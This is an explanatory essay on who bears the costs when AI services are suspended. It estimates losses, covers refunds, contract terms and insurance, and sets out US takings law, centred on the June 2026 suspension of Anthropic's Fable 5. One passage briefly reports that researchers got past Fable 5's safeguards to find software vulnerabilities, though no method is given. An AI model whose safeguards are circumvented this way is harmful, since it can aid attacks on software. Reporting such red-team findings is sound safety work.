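# Who pays when AI systems are suspended: compensation and side payments to firms, users and states

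## What is lost when an AI service is suspended, and who loses it?

Companies that build large AI models mostly sell access to them, not copies. The model runs in a data center, and customers send it questions or tasks over the internet and get back the results. Customers hold nothing that would keep working if the company closed the connection, so one decision can stop a service everywhere at once.

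A suspension is a halt to a running AI service that is intended to be temporary. The provider (the company that runs the model and sells access to it) can suspend its own service, or a government can order it to. Several firms or states could also agree to suspend services together, for example while they investigate a danger that all their systems share. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, switched off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US Commerce Department barred it from giving any foreign national access to them.

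When an AI service is suspended, people's losses range from almost nothing to a great deal. Those who expect to lose the most have the strongest reason to fight the suspension, evade it or refuse to agree to it. Money is the obvious remedy, but "paying for a suspension" can mean several things.

### Refunds, insurance, compensation, side payments and buybacks

Suppose a translation agency runs its work through an AI model, paying the provider $10,000 a month in advance, and the model is suspended for half of June. If the provider returns $5,000, that is a refund of the price of the service the agency didn't receive, regardless of how much harm the suspension did. The agency may also have lost $45,000 of business. If it had bought interruption insurance, its insurer would pay some of that loss under the policy, out of premiums that it and other customers had already paid. If the provider or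 the government pays the $45,000 because the suspension caused the loss, that is compensation, and the agency will have to prove the loss to get it.

A side payment is a transfer, in money or in kind, made to secure consent to an agreement the receiver would otherwise refuse. A country might ask for chips, or for access to someone else's model, before joining a mutual halt. Bargaining determines the amount, so a state that would lose little but can credibly threaten to stay out could get more than a state that would suffer badly but has already agreed.

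A buyback pays an owner to permanently give up equipment or the right to use it. It suits a suspension poorly because the chips must still be available when the service resumes. It could matter, though, if a pause became a lasting limit.

### The provider

The provider's daily loss seems the easiest to measure, by dividing annual sales by 365. Press reports from August and September 2026 put annual sales at nearly $70 billion for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and over $65 billion for Anthropic, or about $190 million and $180 million a day.

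Both figures are now out of date. OpenAI's annualized revenue is about $50 billion, according to Mills (2026), *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The earlier, higher figure came mainly from an attempt to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (Business Standard, 2026, *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate*). Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners such as Amazon, and OpenAI does not. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was still at $50 billion at the end of November, but Reuters could not verify this (The Standard, *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*). Anthropic had reached about $81 billion by October 31, according to its share-sale filing (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). These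 figures work out to roughly $137 million a day for OpenAI and $222 million for Anthropic, though only Anthropic's includes sales through cloud partners.

They are also run rates, which project a recent month over a whole year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscriptions, so one busy month raises the total. The better starting point is the revenue Anthropic booked for July to September, which was $16.956 billion, or about $184 million a day.

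The provider's loss is its lost revenue minus whatever it stops spending once the service is off. Its biggest cost by far is compute, the rented or owned chip time that runs the models. Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute in that quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, which implies compute costs of around $108 million a day. If all of that spending stopped at the moment of suspension, the loss would shrink by more than half.

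Most of Anthropic's spending would continue during a suspension. *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports the company's statement that many portions of its compute agreements are non-cancelable or require payment regardless of usage. The most likely saving is on capacity that the company rents at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) cites the amended filing, which puts the cost of this capacity at $5.0 billion in the third quarter, or about $54 million a day. Even this spending would end only as the contracts ran out. Anthropic would also stop paying commission to its cloud partners, who take about 16% of the revenue that comes through them. Half of its 2025 revenue came that way. If that share has held, the saving is about $15 million a day.

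| If all of Anthropic's sales stopped and it saved... | Loss per day |
| --- | --- |
| nothing | $184 million |
| partners' commission | about $170 million |
| commission and short-term compute | about $115 million |
| commission and all compute | about $61 million |

The third row is probably nearest the truth for a halt of a few months, and the second for a halt of a few days. These are rough estimates, and the true loss would be smaller than the gross figure. Some compute goes into training new models, which can continue while a deployed service is halted. A provider that suspends one model can use the idle chips for another. Some customers would postpone their work until the service came back, so part of the revenue would be delayed rather than lost.

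A longer suspension, by contrast, puts the provider at greater risk because its fixed bills continue. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion falling due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is about $194 million a day, more than the company's daily revenue last summer. These bills are not an additional loss on top of the lost sales calculated above, since they are the reason so little can be deducted from that figure, but they limit how long a provider can survive without revenue. Anthropic had more cash at the end of June than all but two non-bank companies, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, so a suspension of some weeks would be unlikely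 to bankrupt it. A year's suspension could, because the same analysis finds that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments.

A suspended provider can also lose business that never returns. Anthropic warned investors that government actions could cost it revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). After the June order, the forecasting company FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares by late May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at a valuation of $2 trillion. This one short suspension caused investors no loss visible in the share price, although nobody can observe what the price would have been without it.

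### The owners of chips and data centers

Much of the hardware belongs to someone other than the provider. For example, a $1 billion cluster of chips written off over five years loses about $550,000 of book value every day, whether or not it is running, and the owner still owes interest on any money borrowed to buy it. Switching it off saves little besides electricity. These numbers are made up, but the same problem affects any machine that goes out of date quickly, because a month lost at the start of its life is worth far more than a month added at the end.

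Whether the owner loses income depends on the lease. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, at least $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. If the provider has to pay regardless of usage, the owner keeps collecting rent and the provider bears the whole loss for as long as it can pay. Owners who rent by the month lose their customer much sooner.

Amazon rents computing power to Anthropic and also owns a large stake in it. Amazon's second-quarter profit included a $53.4 billion pre-tax gain, mostly from that stake. A suspension that did not reduce Amazon's rental income could still hurt it as a shareholder.

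A suspension can also affect shareholders further from the provider through the stock markets. OpenAI buys from the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* reports that worry over news of OpenAI's stalled revenue contributed to a sell-off in which South Korea's main share index fell 5.2% and Japan's fell 2.7%. OpenAI's growth had only slowed, and other causes were surely at work that day, so the drop is not an estimate of what a suspension would do, but it suggests that losses could spread far beyond the provider.

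### Businesses that build on the model

A deployer is a business or public body that builds its work or products on a provider's model. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 each over the previous year, including around 250 worth at least $10 million each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. More than half of the larger group used both the raw model and one of Anthropic's finished applications, up from about 30% nine months earlier, so they would have more than one product to replace in a suspension.

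The law firm Greenberg Traurig, advising companies after the June order, described models embedded in internal tools, autonomous agents (software that carries out tasks by itself) and any system that passes text or code to the model. A company may not have a list of all these places. The cost of switching is the cost of finding them, connecting another model, testing whether it behaves the same way and retraining staff. The company may pay this cost twice, once when it leaves the suspended model and again when it returns.

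A deployer that spends $10 million a year on an AI service saves about $27,000 for each day the service is suspended, but it loses work that was worth more to it than that. A provider's revenue therefore can't stand in for its customers' losses, because a fee is only the minimum that the service was worth to whoever paid it.

Anthropic may be the clearest case of deep dependence. More than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026 came from Claude. The June order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so a provider can lose the use of its own product at the same time as it loses sales.

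Restarting an AI service also takes work. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* describes a hypothetical hospital whose AI purchasing agent orders supplies just before the connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives, and the agent may order everything again when service returns. Someone has to go through the unfinished tasks by hand before the agents can resume.

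### Individual users

Individual users lose smaller amounts and are harder to find. Lee, in *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, asks the reader to imagine being abroad and checking a suspicious bank transaction with an AI assistant that stops working halfway through. This person has no contract with the AI company and may not know which model the bank uses. The provider's accounts would not record the time they then spend on the phone.

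Subscribers appear in the accounts only at the price they pay. People on free plans barely appear, since advertising on ChatGPT reportedly brings in $3 billion a year, or about $8 million a day, spread over everyone who sees it.

Economists estimate what these users would lose by finding the smallest payment a person would take to go without the service for a set period, such as a month. They call this amount willingness to accept. Researchers offer different sums to different people and record who accepts. In stricter versions, some participants actually receive the money and lose access. If someone pays $20 a month for a tool and wouldn't give it up for a month for less than $60, a $20 refund leaves them $40 short.

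How much people say they would need to be paid to give up AI depends heavily on whether the question covers one chatbot or every AI tool. The answer for one chatbot will be low because people can switch to another. Only the answer for every tool is relevant to a halt that covers all providers, and even then participants imagine going without AI while colleagues and competitors keep using it, which would not happen in a general halt.

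### States

A government loses tax revenue when firms lose profit or lay people off. It may not lose much from AI providers yet, since Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Hardware owners and deployers are more likely to have profits to tax.

Public services are a more immediate worry. Government contracts make up less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*, so the company's sales barely reflected whatever work federal agencies lost when the US president ordered them to stop using its models in February 2026. An ordinary computer failure better illustrates the kind of harm. Microsoft's office software went down for about 24 hours on November 12 and 13, 2026, for technical reasons unrelated to AI. Brazil's National Council of Justice suspended procedural deadlines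 nationwide because lawyers could not reliably get the email codes they needed to file documents. In Hamilton, New Zealand, the city council kept its online counters shut through the weekend while staff checked them one by one, although Microsoft had already begun restoring service.

A country may also lose standing against its rivals. If a state orders its own companies to stop, foreign customers may turn to models from elsewhere, a risk that Fortune (2026) raised about the June order. No one can put a daily figure on this loss, and it may well be the one that governments care about most.

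### Why the losses are so unequal

Go back to the translation agency, which does $3,000 of business a day with the model. If nothing can take the model's place, fifteen days cost it $45,000. If its staff can still do a third of the work by hand, the loss is $30,000. If an older model does nearly as well, bringing in $2,800 a day, and the changeover costs $2,000, the loss comes to $5,000. It is the same halt each time. As a formula, leaving fees aside:

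loss = days × (daily value with the model − daily value with the best substitute) + cost of switching

The factor that varies most from one victim to the next is how good a substitute they have. In June, Anthropic's other models stayed available, as the investors' site Stocktwits reported at the time, so many customers could use an older Claude instead. Customers whose work needed something only the newest models could do did not have that option.

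The next fallback is a rival's model, and Ayub (2026), in *Anthropic's shock suspension of new AI tools is a wake-up call*, urges companies to keep several providers for this reason. This is sensible protection against the suspension of one firm. When customers switch, much of the revenue the suspended firm loses goes to its rivals, so society loses less than the provider does. But rivals need spare chips to serve the extra customers, and last summer Anthropic paid significantly more for compute at short notice just to keep up with its own growth. Having several providers also doesn't help if they all stop at once.

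The remaining fallback is then people who can do the work without the system. Hamilton's residents could still pay a bill at the council's physical counter during the Microsoft failure, and at NHS Supply Chain, which delivers goods to English hospitals, the warehouses kept running while staff telephoned customers. Both had kept staff who knew how to do the job another way. An organisation that has let those people go, or that has used AI from the start and never had a manual procedure, cannot limit its losses this way. This will probably become more common the longer AI systems run without trouble, since a fallback that nobody uses is easy to cut.

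How much a country loses depends on whether it has models of its own. China does, while Europe has "no real answer", in Fortune's words. Ayub, writing from Dubai, adds that a country can host data centers and still depend on another government's decisions about the models inside them. If the United States alone halts its models, Chinese firms carry on, while European firms lose a tool they can't replace at home. A joint halt with China would remove the American fear of losing customers to China, but it would leave European deployers even worse off, with no foreign model to turn to either.

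## Who paid when Claude Fable 5 was switched off in June 2026?

Those who lost money in the June suspension mostly bore the loss themselves. Press reports describe partial refunds for people who had subscribed in the few days before it. Anthropic's standard contracts gave business customers no right to a refund or other compensation.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organizations that use it to defend software against attack, under a program called Project Glasswing. At 5:21 pm Washington time on June 12, the company received a letter ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern, according to Anthropic's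 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

The order left Americans free to use the models, but it took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded the shutdown with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. At 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived, the script received an error message recommending Opus 4.8, an older Claude model.

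The government had acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1, and Anthropic promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. The restored product was slightly worse for customers because the new filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

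### Refunds for recent subscribers

Anthropic emailed customers to offer a prorated refund, according to forum posts collected by VTC News, a Vietnamese outlet. The offer was open to customers who had bought or upgraded a plan between 10 am Pacific time on June 9 and midnight on June 14. Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026) adds that it covered the Pro, Max and Team plans and that customers had to cancel by June 20. *AI Models News* took those details from Forbes and could not confirm them with Anthropic, so the dates are probably right but not certain.

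Suppose someone bought a $100 monthly plan on June 10 to try Fable 5 and cancelled on June 20. If Anthropic prorated the refund by day, the subscriber would get back about $67 but would also lose access to the other Claude models in the plan. Someone who had bought the same plan on June 8 would get no refund, although both subscribers lost Fable 5 on the same evening.

Using the purchase date made some sense as a rough way to guess who had paid because of the new model. Fable 5 came with existing plans at no extra cost during its launch period, as Goosed.ie's *Anthropic pulled Claude Fable on US government orders* pointed out, so nobody had a separate Fable subscription to refund. The deadline was harder on customers because it fell ten days before the government lifted the controls. They had to decide whether to leave without knowing if the model would be back in a week or a year.

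Anthropic's usual terms would have given most of these people less. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make payments non-refundable unless the terms or the law provide otherwise, and exclude liability for suspending a service. They also don't guarantee that any particular feature will stay available, so subscribers have no right to a given model within their plan. The June offer seems to have been voluntary. According to VTC News, some American users complained on forums that they had followed the cancellation link in time and still hadn't been paid. The posts don't show how many users were affected or whether the money came later.

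Customers in the European Union reportedly had more success, because EU law lets a consumer withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. In many forms, this right weakens once the buyer starts using a digital service, but an older European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* let people cancel even after using the service, with a deduction for what they had used. Anthropic's current help page, *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan*, offers prorated refunds within 14 days of purchase in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom. Anyone who subscribed through Apple's App Store has to request a refund from Apple, which makes its own decision.

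The withdrawal right depends on when a customer subscribed, not on whether the service was suspended. A customer in Dublin who subscribed on June 10 could have withdrawn until June 24 even if Fable 5 had worked perfectly, while one who subscribed in March could not use the right, despite also losing the model. The right helped in June only because the suspension came three days after a launch that had drawn in new buyers.

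Subscribers who stayed also received more days of Fable 5 within their plans. At launch, Anthropic had said that ordinary plans would include the model for two weeks, after which users would have to buy credits for it. When the model returned, the company at first included it for only one more week, as Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reported, then extended this to July 12 after complaints online. Including the three days in June, subscribers had the model for about fifteen days, slightly longer than originally promised, although in July they could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it. Anthropic later gave some subscribers free credits to ease the move to paying for Fable 5 by use, but did not present them as compensation for the June suspension.

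### What business customers could claim

Many businesses pay only for what they use, so they had no fees to be refunded for the time Fable 5 was off. Any losses came from work that stopped or slowed down, and they would have needed a claim under their contract to recover those losses.

Consider again the translation agency, with its $10,000 monthly bill and its $45,000 loss. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, would defeat its claim several times over. (The June version may have differed in places, and large customers can negotiate their own contracts.)

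First, Anthropic may suspend a service if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the law prohibits providing it, and it is then not liable for any resulting loss. The government did not publish the legal basis of its order, and Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it was far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an "export". Even if a court later agreed with him, the agency would still have to show that Anthropic's belief had been unreasonable at the time.

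An American agency with only American staff might have a better argument, since the order did not prohibit serving it. Anthropic could answer that it had no way to tell this customer from the others. It could also rely on another ground in the same clause, which allows a suspension when the law would materially raise the cost of providing the service. Checking every user's nationality would surely do so.

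The terms also contain a force majeure clause, which excuses either side from failures caused by circumstances beyond its reasonable control. A government order is a standard example, but the agency could dispute that the clause applies here. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claims the government first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. If that is true, the halt was arguably within Anthropic's control. Anthropic says the government overreacted to a minor finding. An arbitrator would have to decide between the two accounts.

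Even if the agency won that argument, it would not recover its $45,000, because the terms exclude lost profits, lost business and the cost of buying a substitute. Those make up nearly everything a customer loses in a suspension, and all of the agency's claim. The terms also cap any remaining liability at the fees paid over the previous twelve months, but the agency's cap is $120,000, well above its loss, so it does not affect the claim.

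Customers must bring disputes to arbitration individually, because the terms rule out class actions. If ten thousand businesses each lost $2,000, the total would be $20 million, but few would hire a lawyer to recover their share.

Such terms are harsh, but a provider that charges a few cents for a task can't know whether the customer is translating a menu or closing a billion-dollar deal. If it had to cover every customer's losses, it would have to raise prices for all of them, including those who could easily manage without the service for a few weeks. The customer usually knows better than the provider what an interruption would cost and can prepare for it. This argument is weaker when the customer has no comparable service to switch to, and weaker still when every provider offers similar terms.

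Greenberg Traurig advised companies in June to keep records of when they lost access and which substitute they used. The advice was mainly about complying with the order, but a company would need the same records to prove a loss to an insurer or when negotiating with its provider.

### Service credits

Customers without a separately negotiated agreement had no service credits to claim. These credits are discounts on future bills that a provider owes when its service falls below a promised level. Anthropic promises no such level in its standard business terms, under which it supplies the service "as available" and does not warrant that it will be uninterrupted.

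Credits are designed for events like the Microsoft failure of November 2026, so it is a good test of how much they would have helped. The office software was down for about 24 hours in a 30-day month, which is 96.7% uptime.

A city council might pay $20,000 a month under a contract that promises 99.9% uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month, and credits half the monthly fee if uptime drops below 99%. (These terms are invented, but similar contracts are common.) If the service is down for a day, the council gets $10,000 off a later bill, much more than the roughly $667 it would get from a prorated refund.

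The credit stops being generous in a long failure. If the service is off for half the month, the credit is still $10,000, the same as a prorated refund. If it is off for the whole month, the refund would be twice the credit. The credit also doesn't depend on the harm, so the council gets the same amount whether its staff had a quiet day or spent the weekend testing online counters, as they did in Hamilton. Only the account holder gets the credit, so the Brazilian lawyers who couldn't receive their email codes that week would not be able to claim it on an account that belonged to a court.

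Even a customer with negotiated credits might have got nothing in June. Contracts commonly exclude interruptions beyond the provider's control, and Tech Jack Solutions warned business customers that standard service agreements almost never cover a halt ordered by a government. The shutdown also may not have counted as downtime, which many cloud contracts limit to server failures. When Willison lost access, he received a 404 error, the code for a request for something that can't be found. Anthropic's servers were working normally and recommending another model.

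### Insurance

Ordinary business-interruption insurance would probably not have paid. Companies usually buy it as part of their property insurance, and it replaces income lost because of physical damage, such as a fire that closes a factory. Many policies also cover closures by a public authority, but typically only if damage to nearby property has led the authority to block access to the insured premises. On June 13, companies that used Fable 5 could still enter their offices, and the shutdown had not damaged any property.

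Cyber insurance comes closer, because some policies cover income lost when a supplier's computer systems fail, after a waiting period of some hours. But they generally require a security breach or an unplanned failure, and deliberately switching off a working model is neither. Many also exclude losses caused by government orders. Wordings vary a lot, so a customer may have had a policy that applied, but customers can't assume that theirs does.

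Insurers have good reason to be wary of this risk. Fire insurance works because only a few customers have fires, and everyone's premiums pay for those losses. A government order stops a model for all of its users on the same evening, so an insurer that covered many of them would face all their claims at once.

### Anthropic and the government

Anthropic paid for any refunds and for building the new filter, and it lost sales. It has not published a total. The lost sales were probably modest, because subscribers kept paying for their plans and business customers could move their work to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic also charges for.

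Anthropic's posts of June 12 and June 30 mention no payment from the government, no lawsuit over the losses and no insurance claim. Companies often keep settlements and insurance claims confidential, so there may have been some that the posts left out. Anthropic was suing the government at the time, but over the Pentagon's earlier decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Whether the government owed it anything for the June order is a separate legal question.

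The concessions Anthropic did announce went to the government. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In its June 30 post, Anthropic, which had lost sales, promised officials expanded early access to future models, its own technical staff to help test them and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. It described these promises as partly a continuation of work already under way, so they can't all be counted as concessions made to get Fable 5 back.

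### A three-day-old model

The June case is poor evidence of how much a suspension costs. Few companies can have rebuilt their work around Fable 5 in the three days before it was switched off, and those that had could go back to the model they had used the week before. The Glasswing organizations were probably hit hardest, because they had no equal substitute for Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Some of the American organizations waited two weeks for it, and on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign ones.

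The case is better evidence of who pays, because the contract terms are the same however old the model is and whether or not another is available. If a government had ordered every Claude model switched off for three months, after customers had relied on them for years, the same terms would have left those customers with far larger losses.

Payments beyond the contract are harder to predict. Anthropic offered refunds that its terms apparently did not require, and it extended free access when users complained. It had a commercial reason to do both, since annoyed subscribers could switch to OpenAI or Google. If all providers stopped at once, customers could not switch, and providers with no revenue would have much less reason to be generous.

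## Must a government pay when it orders an AI system off?

The United States government probably would not have to pay if it only stopped the service and the suspension lasted about a month. A provider's claim would get stronger the longer the suspension lasted, but its customers would have almost no claim at any point. The answer is similar under European Union law, though the legal reasoning is different.

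The American rule comes from the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". If a state needs a farm for a road, it can take the land without the owner's consent, but it has to pay for it. Lawyers call this a taking. Cases are harder when the owner keeps the farm but the government forbids some use of it. Since 1922 the Supreme Court has accepted that the government must also pay when such a restriction goes too far, but judges still disagree about where the limit is.

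### What a provider owns

A claimant must first show that it owned something the Fifth Amendment protects. Chips and data centers clearly qualify, but the model is a harder case. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright does not cover a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, because they are produced by training and not written by a human. Patents cover only inventions specific enough to define in an application. AI companies therefore rely mostly on trade secret law, which protects valuable information for as long as its owner keeps it secret.

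Trade secrets count as property. The pesticide maker Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency its research data to get its products registered, and the agency wanted to use the data to approve competitors' products. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the agency would have to pay to do so, at least for data Monsanto had submitted while a statute promised secrecy.

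This is of limited help to a suspended provider, because a suspension leaves its trade secrets intact. Anthropic's weights were as secret on June 30 as on June 12. Musser is writing about laws that force companies to disclose information, such as the California statute on training data that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged in December 2025. In March a federal court declined to block the statute because xAI had not shown that the disclosures threatened any secret, and the company has appealed. Publishing a secret destroys it permanently, whereas a suspended model can go back on sale. A suspension would also threaten trade secrets if the government refused to end it until the provider published how its model worked.

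During a suspension, the provider can't run its model for customers, so it loses the use of its property. Whether that loss amounts to a taking depends on how much of the property's value disappears and for how long.

### Total loss, and loss for a time

If a regulation leaves property with no economic use, the government usually has to pay, however good its reasons were. An AI provider would have trouble using this rule because judges disagree about whether it applies to anything except land. When a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas, one judge in the majority thought the companies had suffered a total loss. The other thought the rule covered only land, and reached the same result by the more general test described below.

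The loss must also be total. In 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or see it banned in the United States, and TikTok claimed that this was a taking. A federal appeals court in Washington disagreed that December, because the company could still sell assets including its code, brand and user base. A month later the Supreme Court rejected a free-speech challenge to the law and did not decide the takings question. A provider whose model is off for a month keeps more than TikTok would have, because it still owns the model and can sell its others. In June Anthropic could even have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans if it had been able to identify them.

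The Supreme Court considered temporary restrictions in *First English* (1987). After a flood destroyed the buildings at a church camp in a canyon near Los Angeles, the county temporarily banned rebuilding. The Court held that if a rule takes property, the government must pay for the time the rule was in force, even if it later repeals the rule. The Court did not decide whether this ban was a taking, and a California court later found that it was not.

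*Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) makes it hard for an owner to show that a temporary ban caused a total loss. A planning agency stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared a plan for the area. Landowners argued that losing all use of their land for 32 months was a total loss for that period. The Court refused to treat those months as a separate piece of property. The land still had value because owners could build on it later, so the loss was not total. The justices left such cases to the general test, adding that a ban of more than a year deserves special skepticism.

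That reasoning suits land better than AI, because land does not go out of date. Suppose a model earns money for twelve months before a better one replaces it. A one-month suspension removes a twelfth of its working life, but a 32-month suspension removes all of it, and the owner gets back weights that nobody wants to use. The provider could fairly argue that the longer order is in effect permanent, and the Lake Tahoe ruling doesn't settle that argument because it concerned land.

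### The three Penn Central factors

Most claims therefore depend on a test from *Penn Central* (1978). New York City had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it, and the Supreme Court found no taking. Courts have since considered how much a regulation costs the owner, whether it upsets expectations the owner reasonably relied on when investing, and the character of the government's action.

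The first consideration is how much the provider loses. By the daily estimates given earlier, Anthropic would have lost about $3.5 billion to $5 billion if all its sales had stopped for 30 days last summer. That is at most 0.25% of the $2 trillion at which the company later listed. The provider would prefer a court to consider only the suspended model, which would raise the loss to about 8% in the twelve-month example above. Both figures are far too low to require compensation, since the Supreme Court has upheld rules that cut a property's value by three-quarters without any payment.

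The provider has a stronger case on expectations. Nobody needed a federal license to run a large model in the United States when Anthropic trained Fable 5, so the company could say that it had no reason to expect the order. The government could answer that export controls on sensitive technology are decades old and that Anthropic had long warned about dangerous models. Anthropic will find it harder to claim that the next order was a surprise, because it has now warned investors in writing about government actions.

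Musser calls the meaning of the "character" factor "often mysterious". Roughly, it favors the owner when an order resembles a seizure and the government when the order prevents harm to the public. An order against one company also looks more like a taking than a rule for a whole industry does. A joint suspension of every AI provider would cause much greater losses than the June order, but each provider would therefore have a weaker claim.

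Taken together, the factors weigh against payment for a month's suspension. The case for payment would be serious if the suspension lasted a year, particularly if the model was obsolete by the end.

### Stopping a mine and running one

The nearest precedent for an AI suspension is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958), about an order that closed gold mines during the Second World War. In October 1942 the War Production Board, which directed American industry during the war, ordered nonessential gold mines to stop breaking new ore within seven days and to stop everything except maintenance within sixty, because it needed miners and machinery for copper and other scarce metals. Small mines were exempt. The order lasted until June 30, 1945, nearly 33 months, which is about as long as the Lake Tahoe ban. The owners kept their mines and equipment throughout.

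A lower court ruled that the government owed six companies compensation, and officials estimated that the total bill could reach $30 million to $60 million. The Supreme Court reversed. The majority reasoned that the government had never occupied or used the mines, had no need for the gold, and only wanted the owners to stop using up scarce resources. The majority also considered temporary economic restrictions insignificant compared with the lives that people lose in war without compensation.

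The U.S. Supreme Court majority admitted that the number of gold miners who moved to the other mines was "disappointingly small", but it upheld the order because officials had made a reasoned decision at the time. A provider would therefore gain little by proving afterwards that a suspension had been unnecessary. The Court noted that if officials act arbitrarily, the usual remedy is to ask a judge to stop them.

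The lower court also rejected claims by three mining companies because they could not show that they would have kept working without the order. Earlier rules had already prevented them from getting new machinery. A provider that was about to retire its model, or was short of chips to run it, would have the same difficulty.

On May 1, 1943, the U.S. government seized most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike. Managers had to run them as agents of the government, fly the American flag and put up signs reading "United States Property". The Pewee Coal Company got its mine back on October 12 and sued. All nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that the government had taken the mine, even though it held it for only a few months and left the same people in charge.

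Pewee's mine lost $36,128.96 during the seizure, but the court awarded the company only $2,241.26, mostly for government-ordered extra payments to miners. Four justices would have given it nothing, because it had not shown that the seizure left it worse off. An owner whose property is seized can ordinarily claim its rental value, but Pewee had not asked for that.

The distinction between stopping and using appears again in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952). As Japanese troops entered Manila in December 1941, American army engineers blew up the oil companies' terminals. After the war the government paid for the fuel and vehicles the army had used or destroyed, but refused to pay for the terminals. The majority held that the Constitution did not require payment, because the army had destroyed the terminals to keep them from the enemy and not to use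 them. Justices Douglas and Black dissented, reasoning that terminals destroyed to help win the war had served the public as much as requisitioned food, so the public should pay for them.

The majority relied partly on an old rule that officials may destroy a few buildings to stop a fire without paying the owners. It cited the Lord Mayor of London, who in 1666 refused to pull down forty wooden houses because he feared being held responsible, and half the city burned. An AI system that was breaking into more computer networks every hour might be enough like a fire for this rule to apply. The rule probably would not cover a precautionary halt while researchers look into a possible danger.

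In these cases, the owners had a good claim when the government wanted to use their property and a poor one when it only wanted to keep others from using it. The owner's loss may be the same either way, as the dissenters in the Manila case saw. For AI, the distinction could also give officials a bad incentive to switch a model off for everyone. The government might then owe the owner nothing, whereas it would probably owe money if it took over a data center to keep the model running for hospitals.

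Officials would probably also have had to pay for computing power if they had seized the chip time that Anthropic promised them after the June order. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in 2026 that the federal government take 50% of the stock of the major AI producers, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* readily classed the plan as a taking. Shareholders would find it much harder to win a claim over a suspension that halved the value of the same shares.

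### Industries that need a license

An owner who builds something knowing they will need permission to run it is in an even weaker position. In 1971 Allied-General Nuclear Services began building a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, to recover uranium and plutonium from spent reactor fuel. It had a permit to build the plant but not yet a license to operate it. In April 1977 President Carter put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely because foreign governments could use the plutonium to make weapons, and in December the nuclear regulator ended the licensing proceedings. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but the company sued for $500 million instead of going back to the regulator for its license, according to the U.S. Claims Court in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*.

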